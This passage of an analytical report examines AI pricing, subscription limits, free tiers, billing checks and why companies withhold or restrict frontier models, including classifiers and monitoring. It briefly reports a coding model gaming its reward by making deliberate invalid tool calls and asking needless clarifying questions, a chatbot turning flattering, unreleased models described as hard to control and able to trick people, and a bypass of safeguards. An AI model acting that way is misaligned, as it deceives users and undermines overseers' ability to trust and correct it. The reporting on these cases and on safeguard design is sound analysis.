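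The reward can also reinforce unwanted behavior. Cursor at first discarded attempts with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward.

Direct ratings carry a different risk, because people may like an answer that doesn't help them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become flattering and too quick to agree. OpenAI had used ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward, and later said that this had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. It is harder for a model to get users to keep its code by flattering them, but most conversations don't produce that kind of evidence.

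Cursor's results show that data from users can improve a product. None of these companies has published how much extra profit that improvement brings, so it is still an inference that it justifies selling below cost. Each additional user's data is probably also worth less to a company that already has a lot of it. Random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as many users. OpenAI already has a huge ChatGPT audience and would gain little from a few thousand more developers, whereas Meta opened its API much later and has fewer developers to learn from. Tunguz says no other large provider offers an explicit trade of this kind on its API, and this difference could be why.

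## When companies sell, restrict or withhold their strongest model

A company can profit from a strong model without selling it by using it to train a smaller one or to speed up its own research. It can also sell the model only to customers it trusts, or charge so much that few people buy it. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried most of these options since 2024. At first, the main obstacle to selling the largest models seemed to be the cost of serving them, but by 2026 both companies talked mostly about the models' danger.

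### GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Opus

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, as a research preview for API customers and subscribers to the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. It charged API customers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which was 30 times GPT-4o's input price of $2.50 and 15 times its output price of $10 (Willison, 2025, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*).

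OpenAI attributed GPT-4.5's price to the model's size and the computing it needed. The improvement seems to have been modest for that price. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cites an earlier report that the model, then called Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

At launch, OpenAI warned that it might not keep GPT-4.5 in the API, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In April it gave developers three months' notice, and API access ended on July 14. In a thread on its developer forum, *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, OpenAI said it wanted to "balance support for current capabilities with the development of next-generation models". Some developers were unhappy, and VentureBeat quoted one who asked, "what was the purpose of this model all along?" OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*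 recommends GPT-4.1 or o3 for most purposes. Both cost $2 for input, 97% less than GPT-4.5.

Anthropic never sold Claude 3.5 Opus. Patel, Nishball and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws* (December 2024) that Anthropic had finished training the model and that it performed well. Anthropic then used it to write training data for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score that model's answers. They argued that selling Opus made no economic sense because Sonnet had improved a lot while its serving cost hardly changed.

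Dario Amodei soon disputed part of this story. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* reports that he denied a larger, unreleased model had supplied Sonnet's training data. Both accounts could be true, because he was describing a model trained nine to twelve months earlier. That fits the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 better than the October version, which Patel and colleagues wrote about.

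### Mythos and Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, and made it available only to selected organisations. The model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, and Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start in fixing them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. It priced the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but committed up to $100 million in credits to cover participants' use.

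Anthropic made the general release on June 9, launching one model under two names. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, but only the Glasswing partners could get Claude Mythos 5, which had weaker restrictions on cybersecurity work. Both cost $10 and $50, or 40% of the price of Mythos Preview.

Fable's restrictions depended on classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. When they flagged a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic told the user. Anthropic had set the classifiers broadly enough to catch many harmless requests too, but in early data they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

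Fable was on sale for three days before the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the method gave access only to abilities that weaker models already had. It still trained a new classifier that blocked the method more than 99% of the time but interrupted harmless coding work more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. The government had also asked OpenAI that month to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

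Anthropic kept the two names, Fable and Mythos, for version 5.2 in November and priced both models at $8 and $40. Organisations now apply for Mythos through verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The two models are nearly equivalent for most other work. On a test of scientific research by agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

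Fable resembles IBM's slowed-down laser printer, but IBM charged less for the slower version, whereas Anthropic charges the same for Fable and Mythos. Anthropic therefore doesn't seem to be using the restrictions to charge security firms more. It is more plausible that OpenAI is doing this, because GPT-6 Cyber costs two and a half times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra, though the cost of vetting and monitoring its customers might explain some of the difference.

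### Models that stay inside the company

Anthropic disclosed in an August risk report that it had a stronger model than Mythos 5, called Model 2, and no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Employees used both models "heavily" for coding, agent work and generating data. Model 2 was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to sell.

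OpenAI delayed its next flagship, Astra, the same month. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "critical" cybersecurity abilities in the model. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the threshold, but that its safeguards were good enough for release. Sales began two days later at $10 and $50, the same price as Fable. Willison noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) that a limited set of organisations got it first, with ChatGPT subscribers and API customers to follow within days. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

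In November the gap between public and internal models appeared to be much wider. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who described unreleased models at both companies that were far more powerful than anything on sale and very difficult to control in internal tests. One researcher warned that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release the models safely. Some thought researchers would solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models.

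The staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Customers might then get only products built with them, for example in science or business software. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". It also said it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

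### Danger, scarce chips or research value

A company might withhold a model because it is dangerous, because there aren't enough chips to serve it, or because it is worth more in the company's own research. The three explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Price and access | Timing of the restriction | Later release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Some customers can't buy at any price; access depends on who they are and what they ask | Starts when tests reveal a dangerous ability | When better safeguards pass their tests |
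| Scarce chips | High prices or usage limits for everyone | Starts when demand exceeds capacity | When more chips arrive or serving gets cheaper |
| Research value | No sales, or a price high enough to outbid the company's researchers | Starts when the model becomes useful in-house | When a successor replaces it in-house or a rival catches up |

The explanations based on chips and research overlap when a company's chips are fully used. Suppose a chip earns $5 an hour above its running cost by serving customers. If 20 million chip-hours of research would let the company release its next model a month earlier, and that month is worth $200 million, each chip-hour of research is worth $10. The company should then serve only customers who pay enough to earn it at least $10 per chip-hour.

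That reasoning leads to a high price, but the company needs another reason to refuse every customer. It might fear that rivals would distil the model, or expect to replace it before sales could cover the cost of testing and launching it.

GPT-4.5 fits the scarce-chips explanation fairly well. Any developer could buy it, the price was very high, and OpenAI directed customers to smaller models. But OpenAI also mentioned its next generation of models, whose development needed the same chips, so the chips' value for research could have been just as important. The reason OpenAI withdrew the model instead of raising the price is less clear. A model with few users still occupies chips between requests and takes up engineers' time, so even $150 per million tokens may not have covered the cost of keeping it available.

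Claude 3.5 Opus was reportedly expensive to run and useful for training Sonnet, and either could have been reason enough for Anthropic to keep it off the market. Anthropic could have sold Opus at a high price while using it for training, as it later did with Mythos 5, but it may have expected too few buyers once Sonnet had improved.

Concern about the model's danger is a better explanation of who got Mythos Preview than a chip shortage or a wish to protect a research lead. Anthropic chose organisations that defend important software rather than those willing to pay the most. If it had wanted to protect a research lead, it probably would not have given the model to Google, a direct competitor. The prices of $25 and $125 are weaker evidence of scarcity than they seem, because credits covered much of the early use. Still, a chip shortage would also have been a reason to start with a few dozen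 organisations.

The timing of the general release is consistent with both explanations, danger and a shortage of chips. Anthropic spent the two months after the preview improving its safeguards, as expected if danger was the reason for the delay. But it also gained computing capacity from SpaceX in May and June, so it may have been waiting for chips. The new model may also have been cheaper to serve. A company short of chips would normally raise its price when it opened a model to everyone, but Anthropic cut its price by 60%.

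Scarce chips explain some of the terms on which Anthropic sold Fable. API customers could use the model without a special limit, but Anthropic planned to remove it from flat-fee subscriptions after two weeks unless the company had enough capacity. Danger can't explain this difference, because a harmful request is equally harmful on either plan. *What do Anthropic's recent pricing moves imply for the long-term pricing* interpreted Fable's price, twice that of Opus 4.8, as a way to manage demand while chips were scarce. It predicted that unit prices would rise with consumption for several years, but both Fable and Astra became cheaper in November.

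The June suspension fits none of the three explanations from Anthropic's point of view, because the company had judged Fable safe enough to sell, had customers for it and could serve them. The government disagreed about the danger, or at least wanted time to assess it. Outsiders who see only that a model is gone from a price list could easily mistake such a decision for a commercial one.

OpenAI's conduct in August is the best evidence that a model's danger can outweigh its research value. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. If OpenAI had been delaying Astra only to use it more in-house, it would have had no reason to stop its own researchers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also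 deactivated another unreleased model that had played a key role in a security incident, losing any research value it had.

Whether a company also limits its own use of a model depends on the kind of danger. Keeping the model in-house removes most of the risk that criminals will misuse it, but employees still need protection if the model itself might take harmful actions. For the latter reason, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools inside the company.

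The research explanation only partly fits Model 2. The model was useful in-house, but so was Mythos 5, which Anthropic sold. Anthropic may have withheld Model 2 for ordinary product reasons. It was a modest improvement, and launching it would have required safety testing, documentation and customer support, even though a better model might soon replace it. Anthropic didn't cite danger as the reason, although in the same report it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

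The companies haven't sold the models Mills describes because employees doubt they are safe, but they keep using them because the models are valuable for research. Mills says, for example, that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came from an unreleased version of Claude.

Anthropic also has a strong commercial interest in using its best models for research. According to Mowshowitz, its prospectus describes using AI to improve AI as central to its business, and warns that the company will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Such a company might keep a model in-house even if it were perfectly safe. If Anthropic still didn't release the model after the safeguards improved and it had the chips to serve it, research value would become the more likely explanation.

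### Commercial pressure on safety work

Delaying a flagship model can be expensive. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter of 2026, and in Ramp's data Fable accounted for 11.4% of what businesses spent with Anthropic in roughly its first month. If that share applied to all of Anthropic's revenue, 18 days without Fable would put about $260 million of sales at risk, more than 25% of the company's operating profit for the quarter. The actual loss from the June suspension was probably much smaller, because many customers could use Opus instead. A longer delay could cost more if customers moved to another company and stayed there.

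Safeguards also raise the cost of every answer. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used about 20% as much inference compute as the activity it monitored. In the break-even example from the start of this report, monitoring at that rate would raise the serving cost from $2 to $2.40 per million tokens and lower the margin from $2 to $1.60. The company would then need 125 days instead of 100 to recover its development cost, and it would need more chips to serve the same customers.

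The 20% figure covers training and evaluation inside OpenAI, and the overhead varied widely between tasks. The overhead of monitoring customers may be higher or lower. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar system for the public version, which can pause or stop a customer's task if it detects possible unauthorised behaviour. False alarms delay customers' work, especially on long agent tasks, and may lead some customers to switch to a less cautious rival.

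A company can lose business by limiting how its models are used. In early 2026, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over safety limits. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department hours later, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

#### What staff and the prospectus report

Many people inside the companies think this pressure affects safety. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). That same week, a researcher named Marks publicly attributed the race to commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and said that more senior employees were more concerned (Fortune, 2026). Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager at Anthropic, supported a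 petition to slow development, writing that the pace "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". Some of Mills's sources feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

Employees can see decisions that outsiders can't, and those who speak publicly risk their careers. However, people who sign petitions or talk to reporters are likely to be more worried than their colleagues. Their statements are good evidence that staff feel pressure, but weaker evidence that a company cut short a particular test.

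Anthropic has warned that, without global coordination, companies will make hard safety decisions "while under competitive and geopolitical pressures", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators working within it, but won't slow frontier development on its own. He thought the document played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Investors may not welcome a promise to give up revenue, so a prospectus written for them may understate what Anthropic would do in practice.

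#### Looser safeguards

The changes to Fable in September are a more direct test. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and customers had complained about refusals, cost and data storage. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, about 60% fewer on cybersecurity.

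A classifier that intervenes less often may protect as well as before or may let more harmful requests through, and the number of interventions alone doesn't show which. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and that the old classifier blocks 99 of them along with 4,000 harmless ones. A new classifier that blocks only 600 harmless requests cuts false alarms by 85%. It is a better classifier if it still blocks 99 harmful requests, but if it blocks 90, ten get through instead of one.

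In this case, commercial pressure probably made the first safeguards stricter. Anthropic wanted to launch quickly, so it used broad classifiers that blocked a lot of harmless work and planned to refine them later. Penn, speaking for Anthropic at the launch, told Fortune (2026) that the company wanted to make the model generally available "in a safe manner as soon as we could". Some of the later loosening may have been the refinement Anthropic had promised.

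Data storage is a clearer example of a company relaxing a safeguard. In June Anthropic required 30 days' storage of all business customers' traffic on Fable and Mythos, so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. Some businesses have strict rules against suppliers keeping their data, and Mowshowitz thought the requirement had hurt sales. Anthropic then designed a system that monitors data stored on the customer's own infrastructure. The system wasn't ready when Fable 5.2 came out, so Anthropic lets eligible customers use the model without storage until it is. Classifiers still check these customers' requests, but Anthropic has temporarily given up the protection it required in June.

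#### Time for testing

There is less public evidence about shortened tests. Before Fable's launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around its safeguards without finding one. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one during what Anthropic called "a brief initial testing window". Anthropic released the model anyway, expecting to detect and fix such problems as they appeared. A longer test might have found more, but this doesn't show that the window was short because of competition.

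Both companies have also accepted delays. Anthropic kept Mythos-level abilities from the public for about two months, and in the month before Fable's launch it moved staff from other teams to double the number working on cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI says securing its research systems incurred "great cost and delays". Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so at least this safeguard became stronger while competition was intense.

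OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the risks differently. In August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic argued that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic was reducing interventions on Fable while OpenAI was warning customers to expect more interruptions on Astra. The companies compete for the same customers, so commercial pressure alone can't explain why they moved in opposite directions.

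OpenAI's delay was fairly short. Astra went on sale 27 days after OpenAI first announced that the model might be dangerous, and two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. OpenAI may have finished its safety work by then, or it may not have wanted to leave Anthropic unchallenged any longer. Because OpenAI set the standard for release, ran many of the tests and decided when Astra had passed, we can't tell from the release date alone how much competition influenced the decision.

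## Subscriptions, free access and usage limits

A company that sells its strongest model must also decide whether to include it in a monthly subscription. Heavy users cost more to serve but pay the same flat fee, so the decision depends on how many of them the plan attracts.

### Why a flat price attracts heavy users

Suppose a company sells a plan for $200 a month. If 90% of subscribers each cost $60 a month to serve and the other 10% each cost $1,500, the average cost is $204 (0.9 × $60 + 0.1 × $1,500). The company therefore loses an average of $4 per subscriber each month, even though it makes $140 on each of the less expensive subscribers.

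Raising the price can make the loss worse. At $250 the plan is still a bargain for heavy users, but some light users will cancel. If a third of the light users leave, the average cost per remaining subscriber rises to $266, and the company loses an average of $16 on each. Insurers call this adverse selection. A usage limit works better: if the company keeps the price at $200 and cuts heavy users off once they have cost it $600, the average cost falls to $114 and the plan makes $86 per subscriber.

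Before agents, a subscriber's use was limited by how many answers they could read in a day. An agent can run all night, and a subscriber can run several at once. TechSpot reports that agents can use up to 1,000 times as many tokens as a standard prompt. Most businesses don't run agents around the clock, judging by Ramp's figures for Sundays, but a few subscribers who do are enough to make a flat-rate plan lose money. The last two rows of the table show what happens if agents double the share of heavy users.

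| Plan | Light users | Heavy users | Average cost | Profit per subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200, no limit | 90 | 10 | $204 | −$4 |
| $250, no limit | 60 | 10 | $266 | −$16 |
| $200, limit at $600 | 90 | 10 | $114 | $86 |
| $200, no limit, more agents | 80 | 20 | $348 | −$148 |
| $200, limit at $600, more agents | 80 | 20 | $168 | $32 |

In June 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis measured how much usage paid plans allow. It bought every paid plan from OpenAI and Anthropic, ran long coding tasks until it hit the weekly limits, and valued the tokens it had used at API prices, according to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*. A $200 ChatGPT plan yielded up to $14,000 of tokens a month and a $200 Claude plan about $8,000, TechSpot reports.

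The API price of these tokens differs from what it costs the companies to serve them. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic breaks even on its $200 plan when subscribers use about 10% of their allowance, and OpenAI when they use 5.7%. Both shares come to about $800 of tokens at API prices, so SemiAnalysis must have assumed that serving costs about a quarter of the API price. At that rate, a subscriber who used the whole allowance would cost Anthropic $2,000 a month and OpenAI $3,500. If serving costs only 15% of the API price, the break-even points rise to 17% and 9.5%. The plans' profitability depends on how much of the allowance a typical subscriber uses, which the test can't show.

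Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, estimate that subscriptions bring in 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take more than 40% of the computing it uses for inference. An hour of chip time would then earn six times as much from other customers, a difference that matters most when chips are scarce. Whether subscriptions lose money depends on how much of Anthropic's compute bill goes on inference. Ten per cent of third-quarter revenue is $1.7 billion. Subscribers' 40% share of inference would cost $2.0 billion if inference made up half of the compute bill, but $1.0 billion if it made up a quarter.

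Megalaa and colleagues point out that subscriptions can make sense even at a loss, because they attract customers and publicity. They cite OpenAI's habit of resetting users' limits early as one reason for the recent growth of Codex, the company's coding agent. Heavy users are also often the people who recommend a tool to their employers, who then pay by the token.

### How the limits work

Anthropic's $100 plan has a five-hour limit, a weekly limit across all models and a separate weekly limit for Fable, according to *What is the Max plan?*. The company reserves the right to add other limits "to manage capacity". The weekly limit serves the same purpose as the $600 cap in the example. The five-hour limit spreads use over the day, so the company needs fewer chips at the busiest times. Subscribers who reach a limit can buy usage credits and continue at API rates. This turns the plan into a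 fixed fee plus a price per token, much like the menus that Bergemann and colleagues derive.

Subscribers see only a usage meter that runs from 0 to 100%. Each model and type of token uses up the allowance at its own rate, and the company can change those rates without telling anyone. SemiAnalysis worked out these rates by sending repeated prompts made up almost entirely of one type of token and watching how far the meter moved. The rates don't follow API prices closely, so the same plan can be a much better deal for one kind of work than for another.

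OpenAI changed its limits several times in the autumn. On September 10 it stopped selling new $200 subscriptions because of demand for GPT-6 Astra (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*), which suggests it was short of chips. When sales resumed on September 30, the plan's allowance, measured at API prices, was about half what it had been. OpenAI said that cheaper models and the end of the five-hour limit should make up for the cut. This was plausible for Sol users, because GPT-6 Sol had just gone on sale at half its predecessor's price, so half the allowance bought the same number of tokens. Astra's price hadn't changed, so Astra users probably lost about half their tokens.

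A month later, OpenAI doubled the allowances for Codex and ChatGPT Work on its $100 and $500 plans and cancelled a cut it had announced in September, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI zieht nach* (2026). Subscribers to the $200 plan who already had the higher of its two allowances kept it. Anthropic has also repeatedly dropped planned cuts after complaints, according to Megalaa and colleagues. By September 20, TokenPlans' *Changelog* (2026), which tracks coding subscriptions, had classed five of OpenAI's eight recent changes as better for customers and none as worse. Limits therefore loosen as well as tighten, and they seem to follow the supply of chips and what the other company is offering.

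### Fable 5 in the subscription plans

Anthropic's handling of Fable 5 shows both pressures at work.

| Date in 2026 | Terms for subscribers |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans include Fable until June 22; Anthropic plans to charge usage credits from June 23 |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends Fable for everyone after the US government's order |
| July 1 | Fable returns; subscribers can spend up to half of their weekly limit on it until July 7 |
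| July 7 to 19 | Anthropic extends the offer to July 12 and then to July 19 |
| July 20 | Max and Team Premium keep the half-limit allowance permanently; Pro and Team Standard pay with usage credits and get $100 of them once |

MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports the launch terms, and the newsletter Roo reports the extensions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* confirms the July 19 deadline and the terms that followed.

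Anthropic said it restricted access because it was short of computing capacity. At launch, it planned to return Fable to the subscription plans once it had enough. *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (Sood, 2026) reports that the company later attributed the phased rollout to unexpectedly high demand. *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (Mehta, 2026) reports that, as late as July 7, Anthropic planned to make all subscribers pay by use for Fable from the next day.

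Analysts attributed the change of plan to competition. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argued that GPT-5.6 Sol, and perhaps Moonshot's Kimi model, had made the original plan untenable, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. The Decoder also thought competition was the likely cause. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this, but its accounts support it. In the third quarter the company was renting chips at a premium because it didn't have enough, so a sudden surplus of computing capacity can't explain why it gave subscribers more of its most expensive model.

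The shortage still affected the terms. Anthropic limited Fable to half of the weekly allowance and left it out of the $20 plan, which presumably has far more subscribers than the $100 one. The Decoder reported that Anthropic would also end a temporary bonus on July 20, which would cut both ordinary limits and the Fable allowance by a third. Anthropic often reversed such plans, so the cut may not have lasted.

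For Pro subscribers, the $100 credit covered about 60 of the million-token agent sessions described at the start of this report, at $1.67 each. Once the credit runs out, anyone spending more than $80 a month on credits would do better to move from the $20 plan to the $100 one. Reaching $80 took about 48 sessions a month with Fable 5 and takes about 106 with Fable 5.2, because the same session now costs around $0.75. Pro subscribers therefore have less reason to upgrade.

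Anthropic applied the same rules to Fable 5.1 and 5.2. If it excluded Pro subscribers only because it lacked chips, they should get Fable back as capacity grows and serving becomes cheaper. By early December, they had regained access only through temporary launch offers. The longer the exclusion lasts, the more it looks like ordinary versioning, with the best model reserved for people willing to pay five times as much.

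### Resale, scripts and metered billing

Resellers can profit from the gap between subscription and API prices. Someone who used a $200 plan to generate tokens worth $8,000 at API prices, then sold them for a quarter of that, would collect $2,000. Sharing an account is a smaller version of the same problem. If five of the light users in the example shared one subscription, the company would spend $300 serving them and collect $200, instead of the $1,000 it would collect from five subscriptions. In February 2026, OpenAI's rules for the Pro plan prohibited both practices, along with extracting data automatically and using ChatGPT to power other companies' services.

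A subscriber who writes a script for personal use can use as many tokens as a reseller. In April, Anthropic began charging subscribers separately for using Claude through outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, and softened the change with a one-time credit equal to a month's fee, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Gives Claude Subscribers Free Usage Credits Ahead of Billing Changes*. Anthropic then announced new terms for scripts and for agents built with its Agent SDK, but paused them on June 15. Usage through scripts, outside apps and these agents still counted against ordinary subscription limits, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*.

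Anthropic went further with large businesses, which it now charges for access and bills separately for tokens. Until May, they paid $200 a month for each premium user and $40 for each standard one. Forrester's *Anthropic's Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* explains that these prices worked only while most users consumed a small part of what they had paid for, and that scripts and agents pushed usage beyond that level. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, moved to usage-based billing on June 1, according to the training company Enterprise DNA.

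Metering shifts the cost of heavy use from the AI company to the customer. TechSpot repeats a widely cited story of a company that spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it hadn't limited its employees' access. Under a flat fee, Anthropic would have had to absorb the cost of that use. Businesses have resisted metering less than individual subscribers have, perhaps because businesses can set budgets and hire people to monitor them.

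In October both companies tried an incentive instead. On October 7, Anthropic added monthly API credits equal to the subscription fee on its $100 and $200 plans. Team customers get $20 for each standard seat and $100 for each premium seat, up to $500 in total, according to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*. OpenAI followed on October 29 with credits equal to the fee on its $100, $200 and $500 plans and the same amounts as Anthropic for teams. Neither company gives credits to its $20 subscribers.

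A subscriber who already spends $200 a month on the API now gets the subscription for free. The offer costs the companies much less than it saves the customer. If serving costs a quarter of the API price, a $200 credit costs at most $50, and unused credits expire every month. Neither company's credits cover its own coding agent in normal use, so they don't simply raise the heaviest users' limits. They give developers a reason to run scripts through the API, where the credit is capped at $200, instead of through a subscription that could provide thousands of dollars' worth of tokens. The credits could achieve part of the aim of the changes Anthropic paused in June without taking anything away from subscribers, though Anthropic hasn't described them as a replacement. They also get more developers to build software around a company's API, which makes it harder to switch later.

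### Paying for free users

The cost of serving a free user depends heavily on the model. Suppose a free user asks ten questions a day, each with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. At list prices, this costs $1.58 a month on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 10.5 cents on GPT-6 Luna. If serving costs a quarter of the list price, the user would cost Google about 39 cents a month on Hydrogen and OpenAI less than 3 cents on Luna.

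#### Google's choice of model

Google reduced free access in October and improved it in November. From October 9, people without a subscription could use only Flash-Lite, Google's lightest model, according to the company's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*. Mehta (2026) reported in *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans* that subscribers to AI Plus, the cheapest paid plan, kept the larger Flash model but lost Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both restrictions save computing and give people a reason to upgrade, so we can't tell from them which of the two Google wanted more.

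Five weeks later Google released Hydrogen, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that free users could use it too (*Gemini 4 Hydrogen来了，所有人都能用*, 2026). Google's announcement, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), calls the model fast and cost-efficient. Paying users can select Hydrogen themselves, while free users get it when Google's system selects it automatically. This would let Google send easy questions, or questions at busy times, to a cheaper model.

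Hydrogen scored higher than Gemini 4 Argon on Artificial Analysis's index, although Google sells Argon as the more advanced model. Google has far more casual users than users who program, so it has less reason than most companies to withhold a cheap model that good.

Google also has its search business to protect. It put Hydrogen into Search worldwide on the same day (Stein, 2026, *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*). Search earns money from advertising, so a better free answer can pay for itself by keeping people from taking their questions to ChatGPT, even if it earns nothing directly. Outsiders wouldn't be able to separate this benefit from the rest of Google's advertising revenue. The effect could also be negative, because people who get a full answer on the results page have less reason to click on anything. 凤凰网 notes that Google is under pressure to make money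 from AI search.

#### Advertising and upgrades

OpenAI has no older business of that kind, but it now sells advertising in ChatGPT, and its help pages describe how it bills advertisers. Extra use by a subscriber on a flat fee only adds to OpenAI's costs, whereas extra chatting by a free user lets it show more advertisements. Advertising suits short conversations much better than agents, because a million-token agent session on Hydrogen costs as much as 34 of the short answers above, and nobody may be looking at the screen while it runs.

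OpenAI also uses its coding tool, Codex, to turn free users into paying ones. Subscribers to the $20 Plus plan can buy credits when they reach their Codex limit. OpenAI says that users on the free plan or Go, which is cheaper than Plus, are prompted to upgrade to Plus when they reach theirs. A user on either plan who wants $5 of extra use must therefore pay $20 for Plus or wait.

To see how many upgrades a company needs, let *s* be the share of users who pay, *m* the monthly profit on each of them, *f* the monthly cost of a free user and *a* the advertising income from one. The paying users cover the free ones if

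*s* × *m* ≥ (1 − *s*) × (*f* − *a*).

The table assumes a profit of $10 a month on each paying user.

| Monthly cost of a free user | Advertising income per free user | Share of users who must pay |
|---|---|---|
| $0.03 | none | 0.3% |
| $0.39 | none | 3.8% |
| $0.39 | $0.20 | 1.9% |
| $1.00 | none | 9.1% |

Real values for these quantities are hard to find. OpenAI's total revenue doesn't reveal its conversion rate, because it combines subscriptions at very different prices with payments from businesses and API customers. The existence of a billing system for advertisers doesn't show how much they spend.

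A rough upper limit on the average cost of serving a free ChatGPT user in late 2025 is $1 a month. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $3.2 billion on serving its models over four months in that period, or $800 million a month. If ChatGPT had 800 million users, that was an average of $1 each per month. The cost per free user must have been lower, since the total also includes API customers and paying subscribers, who use more. Serving a token has become cheaper since, but free users may now ask for longer and more complicated work, so the cost per user could have risen or fallen.

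## Tests of billing and of which model answers

API customers get a token count, while subscribers see only a usage meter. But API customers can't check much of what they are billed for. The seller decides how to divide the answer into tokens, counts reasoning that the customer may never read, and runs a model that the customer knows only by name. A dishonest seller could overcount tokens or substitute a cheaper model without changing the list price.

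Suppose a seller charges $20 per million output tokens and spends $10 to serve them. An answer takes 10,000 tokens, half of them hidden reasoning.

| What the seller does | Customer pays | Seller spends | Seller keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills honestly | $0.20 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Reports 10% more tokens for the visible text | $0.21 | $0.10 | $0.11 |
| Reports 20% more hidden reasoning | $0.22 | $0.10 | $0.12 |
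| Answers with a model that costs half as much to run | $0.20 | $0.05 | $0.15 |

Swapping the model is the most profitable of these, but it is the only one that can make the answer worse, so a customer might notice.

### How text becomes tokens

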